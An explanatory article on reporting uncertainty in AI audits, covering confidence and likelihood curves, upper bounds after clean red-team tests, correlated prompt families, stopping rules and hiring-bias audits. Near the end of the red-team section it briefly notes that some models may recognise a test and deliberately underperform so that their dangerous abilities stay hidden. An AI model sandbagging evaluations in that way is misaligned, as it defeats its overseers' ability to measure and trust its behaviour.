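# Likelihood and Confidence Curves versus Single Intervals in AI Audit Reports

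## Intervals, confidence levels and likelihood curves

In an audit or safety test of an AI system, a tester runs the system on a sample of questions or prompts, scores each response, and reports the share that passed or failed. The harm rate, for instance, is the share of trials in which the tester scores the system's output as harmful. The reader wants to know how the system would do on all inputs of that kind, but the test result is only an estimate of this.

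Estimates from samples miss by some amount, so careful reports include a margin of error. This is usually a confidence interval, a range such as "67.2% to 72.8%", at a confidence level chosen by whoever reports the result, generally 95% but sometimes 90% or 99%. Some statisticians have argued for decades that nobody needs to choose a level, because a report could print one curve that shows the intervals at every level, or the closely related likelihood curve. Whether AI audits should do this depends a lot on how people read graphs and on what the people reporting results have to gain, but also on what the curves contain that a single interval leaves out. That last question is statistical, and one example covers nearly all of it.

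### 700 passes out of 1,000

Suppose a language model takes a test of 1,000 items and passes 700. The best single estimate of its true pass rate is 70%. If the items are independent and the model has the same chance of passing each one, the standard error of this estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points. The standard error is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary across repeated samples.

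With this many items, estimates from repeated samples closely follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve around the true value. To get an interval, the tester starts at 70% and goes out z standard errors on each side, where z depends on the confidence level. At 95% confidence, z is 1.96, so the interval extends 1.96 × 1.45 = 2.84 points each way, from 67.2% to 72.8%. The last two columns below are explained shortly.

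| Confidence level | z | Interval for the pass rate | p-value at the ends | Relative likelihood at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 69.0% to 71.0% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 68.1% to 71.9% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 67.2% to 72.8% | 0.05 | 0.147 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 66.3% to 73.7% | 0.01 | 0.036 |

Every row uses the same data. A contract might require a pass rate of at least 67%. The 95% interval lies entirely above 67%, but the 99% interval does not. Both intervals are correct, but a vendor would have a reason to report the 95% interval and a rival the 99% interval.

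Sometimes only one side of an interval matters. If all 300 failures were harmful outputs, the harm rate in the sample is 30%, and a regulator mostly wants to know how much higher the true rate could be. With a one-sided upper confidence bound, the regulator can say at 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 30 + 1.645 × 1.45 = 32.4%. This is also the top of the two-sided 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side, so people arguing over whether to use 90% or 95% may be describing the same limit.

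Now stack the intervals. Draw each one as a horizontal bar, at a height of one minus its confidence level, so that the 99% bar lies at 0.01, the 95% bar at 0.05, the 80% bar at 0.20 and the 50% bar at 0.50. Add the bars for all the levels in between. Their ends trace a tent with curved sides and a point at 70%. This is the confidence curve. (A gradient plot squashes the same stack into a single bar, with shading that fades at higher confidence levels instead of ending at one line.)

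A horizontal line across the curve at any height marks an interval. The curve's height at any pass rate is that rate's p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from that rate as the one observed, if that rate and the other assumptions were correct. A pass rate of 68% has a p-value of about 0.17, and 67% about 0.04. The curve is therefore also called the p-value function. *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2020) calls it a compatibility curve, since its height shows how compatible each value is with the data.

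The same data can give slightly different curves. *Support Functions* (Aickin, 2025) points out that any complete set of nested intervals will produce a curve, and there are several respectable formulas for an interval around a proportion. CRAN's *pvaluefunctions package*, free software for drawing these curves, uses a formula by Wilson whose limits never fall below 0% or rise above 100%. In the running example, it moves the lower end of the 95% interval from 67.2% to 67.1%, a negligible difference. The choice of formula matters more for a harm that turned up twice in 50 trials, so a reporter who prints the whole curve can still alter it slightly by choosing a different formula.

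### What the 95% refers to

The percentage describes the method used to compute the interval. If a tester repeatedly drew new sets of 1,000 items from the same pool and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true pass rate. The single interval in the report either contains it or doesn't. It is therefore wrong to read "67.2% to 72.8%" as a 95% probability that the true rate lies in that range, although almost everyone does. The term has caused trouble since it was introduced. Rafi and Greenland recount that when Jerzy Neyman discussed his new concept at the Royal Statistical Society in 1934, Arthur Bowley replied that he was not sure it wasn't "a confidence trick".

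A second test of 1,000 items would have its own sampling error, and on average its score would fall inside the first test's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, so the interval should not be read as a forecast of the next score. The interval also covers only sampling error. If the graders scored badly, or the test items had leaked into the model's training data, the interval would not widen to account for it. Rafi and Greenland reject "uncertainty interval" as a replacement name because the interval leaves out uncertainty about the assumptions.

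The 95% guarantee assumes that the tester chose that level beforehand. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) deals with tests where someone picks the level after seeing the results. The usual guarantee on a test's error rate covers only levels fixed in advance or chosen independently of the data, and picking afterwards distorts the real error rate. The same problem affects intervals, because an interval is the set of values that a test at the matching level fails to reject. If the vendor with the 67% bar tries 99%, dislikes the result and prints 95%, the usual 95% guarantee no longer applies to the published interval. Publishing the full curve removes the vendor's choice of level, though a reader can still pick a favourite level from it.

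A credible interval does give the probability that people want. It is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before the test. If the analyst's prior treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the 95% credible interval here is about 67.1% to 72.8%, almost the same as the confidence interval. If the prior is instead as strong as an earlier test with 600 passes in 1,000, the same new data give 62.9% to 67.1%. Both calculations are correct, but how good the second interval is depends on whether the earlier evidence applies to this model.

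### The likelihood curve

The likelihood curve does not use a prior. It is based on the probability of the actual result, exactly 700 passes in 1,000, at each possible true pass rate. That probability is 2.75% if the true rate is 70%, 1.09% if it is 68%, and about 0.01% if it is 65%. Dividing each probability by the largest gives heights of 1, 0.39 and 0.004. The curve plots the height for every possible pass rate.

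Scaling the peak to 1 loses no information. Lew (2013), in *To P or not to P*, explains that a likelihood has meaning only up to a constant factor, because the raw probability of an observation depends on how finely one records it. The information is in the ratio between two heights, which measures how strongly the data support one value over the other. For example, the result of 700 passes is about two and a half times as probable if the true rate is 70% as it is if the true rate is 68%.

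The likelihood curve is not a probability distribution, although it looks like one. Goodman (1993), in *p Values, Hypothesis Tests, and Likelihood*, quotes R. A. Fisher's comparison of the likelihood of "A or B" to "the income of Peter or Paul", which you can't know until somebody tells you which man is meant. So the area under the curve between 68% and 72% is not the chance that the truth lies there. Calculating that chance requires multiplying the curve by a prior, which leads back to credible intervals.

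Cutting the likelihood curve at a chosen height gives an interval, as with the confidence curve. This likelihood interval contains all values whose likelihood is at least a stated fraction of the peak. A common fraction is one eighth, which here gives about 67% to 73%. The number 8 goes back to the statistician Richard Royall, who, according to the textbook chapter *Likelihoods*, counted a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong. These thresholds are conventions, as 95% is, so switching to one eighth does little to make the interval less arbitrary, and a report has to print the whole curve to avoid an arbitrary cutoff.

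In the normal case, a value's distance from the estimate in standard errors, z, fixes its height on both curves, so you can turn one curve into the other by relabelling the vertical axis. The value's relative likelihood is exp(−z²/2). At the ends of the 95% interval, z is 1.96 and the relative likelihood is exp(−1.92) = 0.147, so the data are 6.8 times as probable under the best-fitting value as under either end. Rafi and Greenland tabulate the same conversion, pairing a p-value of 0.05 with a ratio of 6.83 and a p-value of 0.01 with a ratio of 27.6.

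The labels still affect how strong the evidence seems. A p-value of 0.05 sounds like odds of twenty to one against the hypothesis, but the corresponding likelihood ratio is under seven. Goodman used this kind of comparison to argue that p-values substantially overstate the evidence against a hypothesis.

The link is approximate for real counts. With the exact probabilities for 700 passes in 1,000, the relative likelihood is about 0.16 at the lower end of the 95% interval and 0.14 at the upper end. The difference is small because 700 and 300 are both large. When harmful outputs are rare, the curve is very lopsided and the formula no longer works.

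### What a single interval throws away

Advocates of likelihood curves sometimes call them lossless, meaning that they keep all the information in the data about the unknown quantity if the assumed model is right. The claim rests on an idea called sufficiency.

Suppose the auditor has the full log of the test, which records whether each of the 1,000 items passed or failed. Let θ be the true pass rate. Under the model, any particular log with 700 passes has probability θ⁷⁰⁰(1 − θ)³⁰⁰, regardless of their order. So once you know there were 700 passes, every ordering is equally probable whatever the value of θ, and the order adds no information about θ. Statisticians therefore call the number of passes a sufficient statistic. The likelihood curve is this same expression plotted against θ. It keeps everything in the log that bears on θ, because you can recover the counts from the location of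 its peak (70%) and its narrowness (which gives the 1,000 items).

All of this depends on the statistical model. If the items came in related batches, their order and grouping would then matter, and the curve would be too narrow. Readers might also use the log to answer other questions, such as whether the AI failed mostly on one topic, but a curve for the overall pass rate doesn't contain that information.

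A single interval reports two numbers and, like a p-value, shows the reader only one slice of the curve. According to *Alternative to the statistical mass confusion of testing for “no effect”*, a p-value starts from two magnitudes and reports the fraction of a distribution that they mark off, while an interval starts from the fraction and reports two magnitudes.

In the running example, reporting only the interval loses little information. The midpoint of 67.2% to 72.8% is 70%, and half the width divided by 1.96 is the standard error, apart from rounding. Anyone can redraw the whole curve from those two numbers. *Living with P Values* (Greenland and Poole, 2013) makes a similar point about p-values and intervals: you can compute a p-value from an interval, and you can nearly always compute the interval from the estimate and the p-value, so each is redundant once you have the other. Reporting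 "700 of 1,000" also keeps all the information under the model, and takes up less room than a graph. When an estimate is roughly normal, the case for printing the curve therefore has to rest on what it helps readers notice, since they could already calculate it from the interval.

Reporting an interval instead of the curve loses important information when the curve is lopsided or when the report gives only one bound. For example, the one-sided statement "the harm rate is below 32.4% at 95% confidence" fits both 300 harmful outputs in 1,000 trials and 31 in 120, although the second estimate is only 25.8% and is far more uncertain. Readers can't tell from the bound alone which test produced it.

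Readers can also misinterpret an interval that is reported correctly. Rafi and Greenland reanalyse a study of antidepressant prescriptions in pregnancy and autism in the children. The study's adjusted estimate was a 61% higher rate of diagnosis among exposed children, a hazard ratio of 1.61, with a 95% interval from 0.997 to 2.59. Because the interval just included 1, the value for no difference, the paper reported no association, and the press repeated it. On the curve, no difference has a p-value of 0.05 and a doubling of the rate has one of 0.37, so a doubling fits the data much better than no difference does. Every number in the original paper was right, and an attentive reader could have seen the problem from the interval, but people used it as a yes-or-no test. Psychologists describe a related habit, the cliff effect, in which readers' confidence drops suddenly when a result crosses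 a conventional cut-off. A graph with no edge at 95% might discourage that, but experiments would have to test whether it does.

Likelihood curves are also easy to combine. If a second auditor independently tests the same model on 1,000 similar items and counts 660 passes, multiplying the two curves and rescaling gives the curve for 1,360 passes in 2,000. When the estimates are bell-shaped, a weighted average calculated from the intervals gives much the same result, but this method isn't safe for rare harms.

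### Sixty years of proposals

Birnbaum (1961), in *A Unified Theory of Estimation, I*, combined point estimates, confidence limits and confidence intervals in one "omnibus" object, which he named the confidence curve. Aickin writes that Birnbaum's work on the curves had no influence until 1987, when the epidemiologist Charles Poole proposed them as a serious alternative to the usual reporting. Aickin thinks Birnbaum wanted only to show that tests and intervals were fundamentally the same. That may understate Birnbaum's aim, since he describes the curves in his abstract as useful in some applications.

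The idea has come up repeatedly since then. Fraser, Reid and Wong (2003), in *Inference for bounded parameters*, applied it to a dispute among physicists about counting rare signals against background noise, a reasonable analogue for counting rare harmful outputs. Most of that discussion was about how to construct the right confidence interval, but they argued for the likelihood function and the p-value function. Rafi and Greenland observe that people have promoted such graphs for decades, but that adoption "has been slight".

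A more radical version comes from *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the explainer website Arbital. In it, a character called the Bayesian tells a working scientist to give up p-values and report likelihoods. The example is a coin that lands heads five times and then tails. A fair coin has a 1.6% chance of producing that exact sequence, and a coin biased to land heads five times in six has a 6.7% chance, so the data favour the biased coin by about 4.3 to 1. Unlike a p-value, this ratio doesn't depend on why the experimenter stopped at six flips. The Bayesian says journals should print the raw data plus some helpful likelihoods, but "never posteriors", the final probabilities that come from combining likelihoods with a prior, which readers should work out for themselves.

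This division of labour is attractive for audits. A regulator and a developer may have very different priors about a model's safety, and both can use the same curve. A developer also often can't publish test items without spoiling the test, but can publish a curve without revealing them. The dialogue has limits, though, and Yudkowsky states some of them at the top. He is a Bayesian, the scientist's side may not get a fair hearing, and adoption by the scientific community within ten years didn't look realistic. The Bayesian in the dialogue also concedes that a huge likelihood ratio can mean very little. After twenty-odd flips, the hypothesis that someone rigged the coin to produce exactly that sequence has a likelihood at least a million times that of the fair coin, yet no sensible person believes it. The proposal also puts raw data first and adds the curve as a convenience for people who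 want to test hypotheses the experimenter thought of.

Infanger and Schmidt-Trucksäss (2019), in *P value functions*, make the mildest proposal and the one closest to ordinary practice. They recommend the curves to medical researchers and supply free software, which was still being updated in May 2026. They assert that the curves "require minimal retraining" and "are easily interpreted", which matters for audit reports because their readers include officials and journalists with no statistical training. Statistics Views' *Layman’s abstract for paper on P value functions* supports this by arguing that the curves are essentially graphs of p-values and confidence limits, so people who know those already know most of what they need. That is plausible for statisticians, but on the evidence of the last ninety years, most people don't understand p-values and confidence limits. The abstract describes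 worked examples from recent medical papers but no experiment testing whether people can read the curves. Rafi and Greenland, who want the same reform, acknowledge that there is "scant empirical evidence" that any such proposal, including theirs, improves reporting unless editors and reviewers enforce proper interpretation, and they ask for formal experiments.

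## A red-team test that finds no harmful output

Developers check new AI models with red-team tests, in which people or programs send prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Sometimes no prompt in the set succeeds. The bell-curve method is useless for this result because the estimated harm rate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% at every confidence level. The exact calculation takes only a few lines and gives the simplest curve an AI audit is likely to contain.

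### Zero in 520

Suppose a model gives no harmful output on a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited public set of adversarial prompts. If the true harm rate is p and the prompts are independent, the likelihood is (1 − p)⁵²⁰, the chance of 520 harmless answers in a row. It equals 1 when p is zero and falls as p rises, so the curve has no left-hand side and needs no rescaling to peak at 1.

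To get an upper bound on the harm rate at confidence level c, the tester finds the rate p at which a clean result would have probability 1 − c. Solving (1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 1 − c gives p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/520). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small clinical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction.

| Confidence level | Upper bound on the harm rate | The same, as one in | Likelihood at the bound |
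|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13% | 751 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.31% | 324 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0.57% | 174 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.88% | 113 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 1.32% | 76 | 0.001 |

The last bound is ten times the first, on the same data.

The likelihood column is one minus the confidence level because the likelihood curve and the one-sided p-value function are the same here. The one-sided p-value of a harm rate p is the probability, at that rate, of a count no higher than the observed one. The observed count is zero and no count can be lower, so the p-value is (1 − p)⁵²⁰, which is also the likelihood. An auditor can therefore use one graph for both.

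The p-value and likelihood curves coincide for a clean test, so Goodman's complaint that p-values overstate the evidence does not apply. For a bell-shaped estimate, a one-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of less than 4. For a clean test it corresponds to exactly 20, because a clean result is certain at a harm rate of zero and has a 5% chance at a rate of 0.57%. The one-eighth likelihood interval extends to 0.40%, which is also the upper bound at 87.5% confidence. The curves separate once there is one failure, because the p-value then adds the probability of zero failures to the probability of one.

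As before, readers can redraw the curve from the counts but not from a bound alone. "Below 0.57% at 95% confidence" fits both a clean run of 520 prompts and a run of 824 with one harmful output. The curve for the longer test peaks at 0.12% and has no height at a rate of zero, since a harm that has happened once can't have a rate of zero. Someone who sees only the bound can't tell whether the model has ever produced the harmful output, which is probably the first thing a regulator would ask.

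The rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound as 3/n after n trials with no events. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so setting this to 0.05 gives an np of about 3. For 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.577%, and the exact bound is 0.574%. The 3 is specific to 95% confidence. The rule would be 0.7/n at 50%, 4.6/n at 99%, and 6.9/n at 99.9%.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations, provided their series had more than 30 patients. It credited the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. Drug regulators also ask companies to use the rule when estimating how often a side effect that never appeared in their trials might occur, according to *Exploring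 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024). The same article notes that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

An upper bound is a pessimistic figure, but people use it as if it were an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The agent it would replace causes them in about 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's risk. But if the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the data are weak evidence about which is safer. The height of the curve at 0.15% shows this, but the upper bound alone does not.

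The problem was personal for Winkler's coauthor Smith, whose newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To find the chance that she had the disorder, they needed the test's false-positive rate. Using the 95% upper bound for that rate, which looks cautious, puts her chance at about 2%, while using their best estimate puts it at about 5%. The high estimate of the false-positive rate therefore gave a low estimate of the risk that mattered to the family. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should report the whole distribution and leave caution to whoever makes the decision.

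They use "the whole distribution" to mean a Bayesian one, which needs a prior, and the choice of prior matters a lot when there are zero events. For 0 of 520, a prior that treats all harm rates as equally plausible gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%, the same as the confidence bound to two decimal places. Another standard "noninformative" prior, which puts extra weight near 0% and 100%, gives 0.37%. Two sensible readers of the same likelihood curve may therefore reach quite different upper limits after a clean test. In the earlier example of 700 passes in 1,000, switching between these priors would change almost nothing.

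Bounds are also a poor way to combine results from several tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when people combine several risks. Suppose a developer tests ten equally weighted categories of harm with 520 prompts each and finds no harmful output. The average of the ten 95% bounds is 0.57%, but the 5,200 clean trials together give a 95% bound of 0.058% on the average harm rate, a tenth as large. Multiplying the ten likelihood curves gives the right answer, as does pooling the ten counts.

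### How much a clean result can establish

A harm rate of 0.57% would be reassuring for mild rudeness and terrible for instructions that could help someone cause mass casualties. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out which claims a clean test can support at which harm rates. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, published the analysis in July 2026 and applied it to eight sets of test prompts. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts, and the largest, a version of SafetyBench, has 2,100. The central calculation is the chance that a model with a given true harm rate passes without any failure:

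| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The 520-prompt column lists four heights on the likelihood curve from the last section. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass a test the size of AdvBench more often than not, and one that fails once in 10,000 would nearly always pass.

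A test needs 299 prompts to rule out a harm rate of 1% with less than a 5% chance of a false pass, and seven of the eight prompt sets are large enough. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts, and none of the sets has that many. Kaur argues that safety tests are therefore adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Kaur thinks critics go too far when they call the tests worthless, and that developers do too when they cite a clean result as evidence about catastrophic misuse.

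The calculations are correct, but they use only the size of each set. Kaur acknowledges that the harm rates are assumed. The sets also measure different things. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. So the "audit" shows only that seven of the eight tests have enough prompts, not that any of them works well at a 1% harm rate.

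Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two particular harm rates, one half the other. The answer is a likelihood ratio, which can be read from the curve. Zero failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable if the true rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. Between 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3. A tenfold shift would take 458 failure-free prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a test can't produce even a twofold shift once the harm is rarer than about 1 in 70,000, and Kaur wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence for such rare harms.

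The paper makes the surprising claim that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. With 520 prompts, this is true for harm rates above roughly 0.13%, but the comparison is a bit misleading at 1%. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either and also favours the safer model. Kaur acknowledges this and puts the turning point, above which one failure favours the safer model, at about 0.27%. A test with no failures outweighs a failure that counts against the model only for harm rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

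Comparing two models takes far more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one. If the older model fails 1% of the time and the newer model 0.5%, a test of 520 prompts on each has a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% threshold. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

### Prompts that come in families

All these figures assume 520 independent trials, but test authors often write a few templates and then produce many variations on each. A model that handles one variation safely will probably handle others from the same template safely too, so each additional variation adds less information than an independent prompt would.

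Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all the same). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be about as informative. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 274.

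If you put 274 into the formula for a clean test, the 95% upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. This figure is rough because the design effect describes how much an estimate varies and was not meant for calculating an upper bound from a zero count. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the harm rate differ between families. For the same 52 families of ten, that gives a bound of about 0.82%. If the members of a family always passed or failed together, there would be only 52 independent trials, and the bound would be 5.6%.

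So the steepness of the curve depends heavily on ρ, but a clean test gives no way to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same and there is no variation to compare within and between families. The tester has to borrow a value from another test or assume one. The printed curve looks equally smooth and authoritative whatever value the tester uses, and a reader couldn't tell from the graph if the tester had ignored the families altogether.

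Real tests show correlations large enough to matter. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, in Google's Gemini models. Its 8,830 responses came from 350 prompts reused across eight models and three sets of safety instructions. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171 and the design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the paper's 95% intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The paper disclosed this in its limitations section but left the intervals unchanged, on the grounds that the main effects kept their direction in a corrected analysis. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), which groups prompts by similarity of meaning, also finds that the usual methods overstate the number of independent samples.

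Sometimes a report leaves out even the counts that a correction would need. Kaur's example is the model card, or technical summary, that Anthropic published for its Claude 2 model in July 2023. On 4 of 328 prompts, Claude 2 gave a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the estimate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, and anyone can draw the full curve from those counts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which is arguably the figure that matters, since users receive responses.

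If a prompt counted as a failure when any of its five responses was harmful, the four failed prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, about half the responses to one of the four were harmful, which narrows the range only slightly. Reporting the total number of harmful responses would remove this uncertainty, but drawing the curve for 4 in 328 more carefully would not, because that curve covers only sampling error.

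The public announcement, Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), gave less detail. It reported that the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 on an internal red-team evaluation. A reader can't draw a likelihood or confidence curve from that ratio alone. Kaur reviewed nine such disclosures from leading developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials. None of the nine disclosures described how correlated the outcomes were.

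### When the tester decides to stop

The likelihood curve also doesn't depend on when the tester planned to stop. Suppose one auditor plans to run 300 prompts, and one of them produces a harmful output. Another plans to stop at the first harmful output, which comes on prompt 300. Both have one failure in 300 prompts, so their likelihood curves have the same shape.

For the auditor with the fixed total, the probability of this result is 300 × p × (1 − p)²⁹⁹, because the failure could have come at any of 300 positions. For the auditor who stops at the first failure, it is p × (1 − p)²⁹⁹, because the failure had to come last. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 300, which disappears when you scale each curve to a peak of 1, so the likelihood curves are identical and peak at p = 0.33%.

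The two plans give different confidence bounds because a bound depends on which results would have looked at least as good as the one observed. If the plan was to run 300 prompts, those results are zero failures or one failure. Together they have a 5% probability when the harm rate is 1.57%, so that is the 95% upper bound. If the plan was to stop at the first failure, those results are a first failure on prompt 300 or later. This requires passing the first 299 prompts, which has a 5% probability when the harm rate is 1.0%, so the upper bound is 1.0%. If a regulator's limit were 1.2%, the same log of 300 answers would fail under the first plan and pass under the second.

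The second auditor gets the same bound as someone who ran 299 prompts and saw no failures, because under the second auditor's plan a failure was certain to come eventually and only its timing was informative.

People who think the two auditors have the same evidence are applying the likelihood principle, which holds that two results support the same conclusions about an unknown quantity if their likelihoods for it are proportional. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote that two such results "have exactly the same thing to say" about the unknown. On this view, the auditor's intentions are not evidence about the AI model.

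In 1962, Allan Birnbaum, who had named the confidence curve a year earlier, argued for the likelihood principle from two ideas that most statisticians accept. One is sufficiency, which justified ignoring the order of the items in the running example of 700 passes. The other is conditionality: if a coin flip decides which of two instruments you use, you should judge the measurement only by the instrument you used.

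Suppose a coin flip had decided which auditor's plan to follow. In that combined experiment, "one failure in 300" is a sufficient summary, because knowing which plan produced it adds no information about p. The two results are therefore equivalent within the combined experiment, by the sufficiency principle. By the conditionality principle, each result also means the same as it would if the auditor had run that plan without a coin flip. The two results are therefore equivalent even without the coin flip, and confidence bounds should not differ between them.

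Statisticians still disagree about whether Birnbaum's proof works. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects that the first step judges the results by averaging over both plans and the next by one plan alone, and that nobody can consistently do both. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argues that the theorem needs a further, unstated assumption. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) replies that Mayo's version of conditionality isn't Birnbaum's and that the theorem is "logically sound". *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) makes a similar complaint about Mayo's version of sufficiency and also defends the proof.

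The likelihood principle faces a practical objection whichever side is right about its proof. Frequentists, who judge a statistical method by how often it leads to error, point out that a tester can exploit a flexible stopping rule. Suppose a developer needs a 95% upper bound of 1% or less. It runs 299 prompts and stops if there are no failures. With one failure it continues to 473 prompts, where one failure still meets the target, and with two it continues to 628, where two still do. A model with a true harm rate of exactly 1% should get a passing bound at most 5% of the time, but these three chances raise that to about 9%, and more chances would raise it further. After 628 prompts, the likelihood curve is the same as if the developer had planned that number from the start.

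Mayo gives a more extreme case, in which a researcher keeps collecting data until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero. With enough data, this will happen even when the true value is zero. The likelihood curve will then be 6.8 times as high at the best-fitting value as at the true value.

Defenders of likelihood have a decent answer to part of the problem. If two harm rates are fixed before the test and one of them is true, the chance that the data ever favour the false one by 20 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the tester stops. That guarantee is better than anything an ordinary confidence interval offers. It fails when the comparison is with the peak of the curve, because the data determine where the peak is. Mayo's *Rejoinder* (2014) recounts that by 1968 Birnbaum had come to find the likelihood principle plausible only when there were just two possible values,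 fixed in advance. He thought that otherwise it allowed interpretations that "can be seriously misleading with high probability", and he later rejected it.

An auditor can serve both frequentists and followers of Savage by printing the likelihood curve and stating the plan for ending the test. Frequentists can then calculate the bound that fits the plan, and followers of Savage can ignore the plan. If the report prints a confidence curve instead, the calculation already includes the plan, and readers have to trust that the auditor described it honestly.

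The bounds in the first table still hold for a clean run of 520 if the tester followed the common plan of stopping at the first failure or at prompt 520, whichever came first. The probability of reaching the end without a failure is still (1 − p)⁵²⁰. Discarding failed runs, however, makes a clean result more likely. When the true harm rate is 0.57%, a single batch has a 5% chance of being clean, but a tester who can try up to three fresh batches and publish the first clean one has a 14% chance of finding one. Both schools of statistics would call the published curve wrong because it leaves out data, but readers can't detect the omission from the curve.

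### Test prompts and real use

The p on the horizontal axis is the harm rate for prompts like those in the test, as measured by that test's scoring. Any link between p and the harm rate among actual users is an assumption that can't be checked with a likelihood or confidence curve. In principle, a model could produce no harmful output in the test, however many such prompts were tested, and still respond harmfully to nearly every prompt of some kind that the test leaves out.

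Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another adversarial set, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the test sets scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. A second method, based more on meaning than wording, gave nearly the same figures. Red-team prompts are supposed to differ from ordinary use, so this gap is not in itself a flaw. The useful comparison would be with the prompts that malicious users send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

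A finding of zero harmful outputs also depends on how well the scorer detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. The curve accounts only for sample size. If an automated scorer misses half of all harmful outputs, then zero flagged outputs in 520 puts the 95% upper bound on the real harm rate at 1.15%, twice the figure from the formula.

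Thoroughness also depends on whether the prompts could have brought out the harmful behaviour. Kaur suggests checking this by running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If a red-team exercise succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of safety. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the ratio is only 1.5. Developers often have suitable models, according to Kaur, but almost none report the result. Even a good result might not carry over to the model being audited, because some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it. Such a model will produce no harmful output, and a correctly calculated curve will not reveal its dangerous ability.

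## Bias audits of hiring systems

A bias audit of hiring software compares the rates of two groups, usually by dividing one by the other. Because both rates are uncertain, the curve takes more work to draw than it does for a red-team test, which estimates only one rate.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and a summary of the audit is public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the calculations. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, then divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them,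 the auditor uses the share of each group who score above the overall median. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

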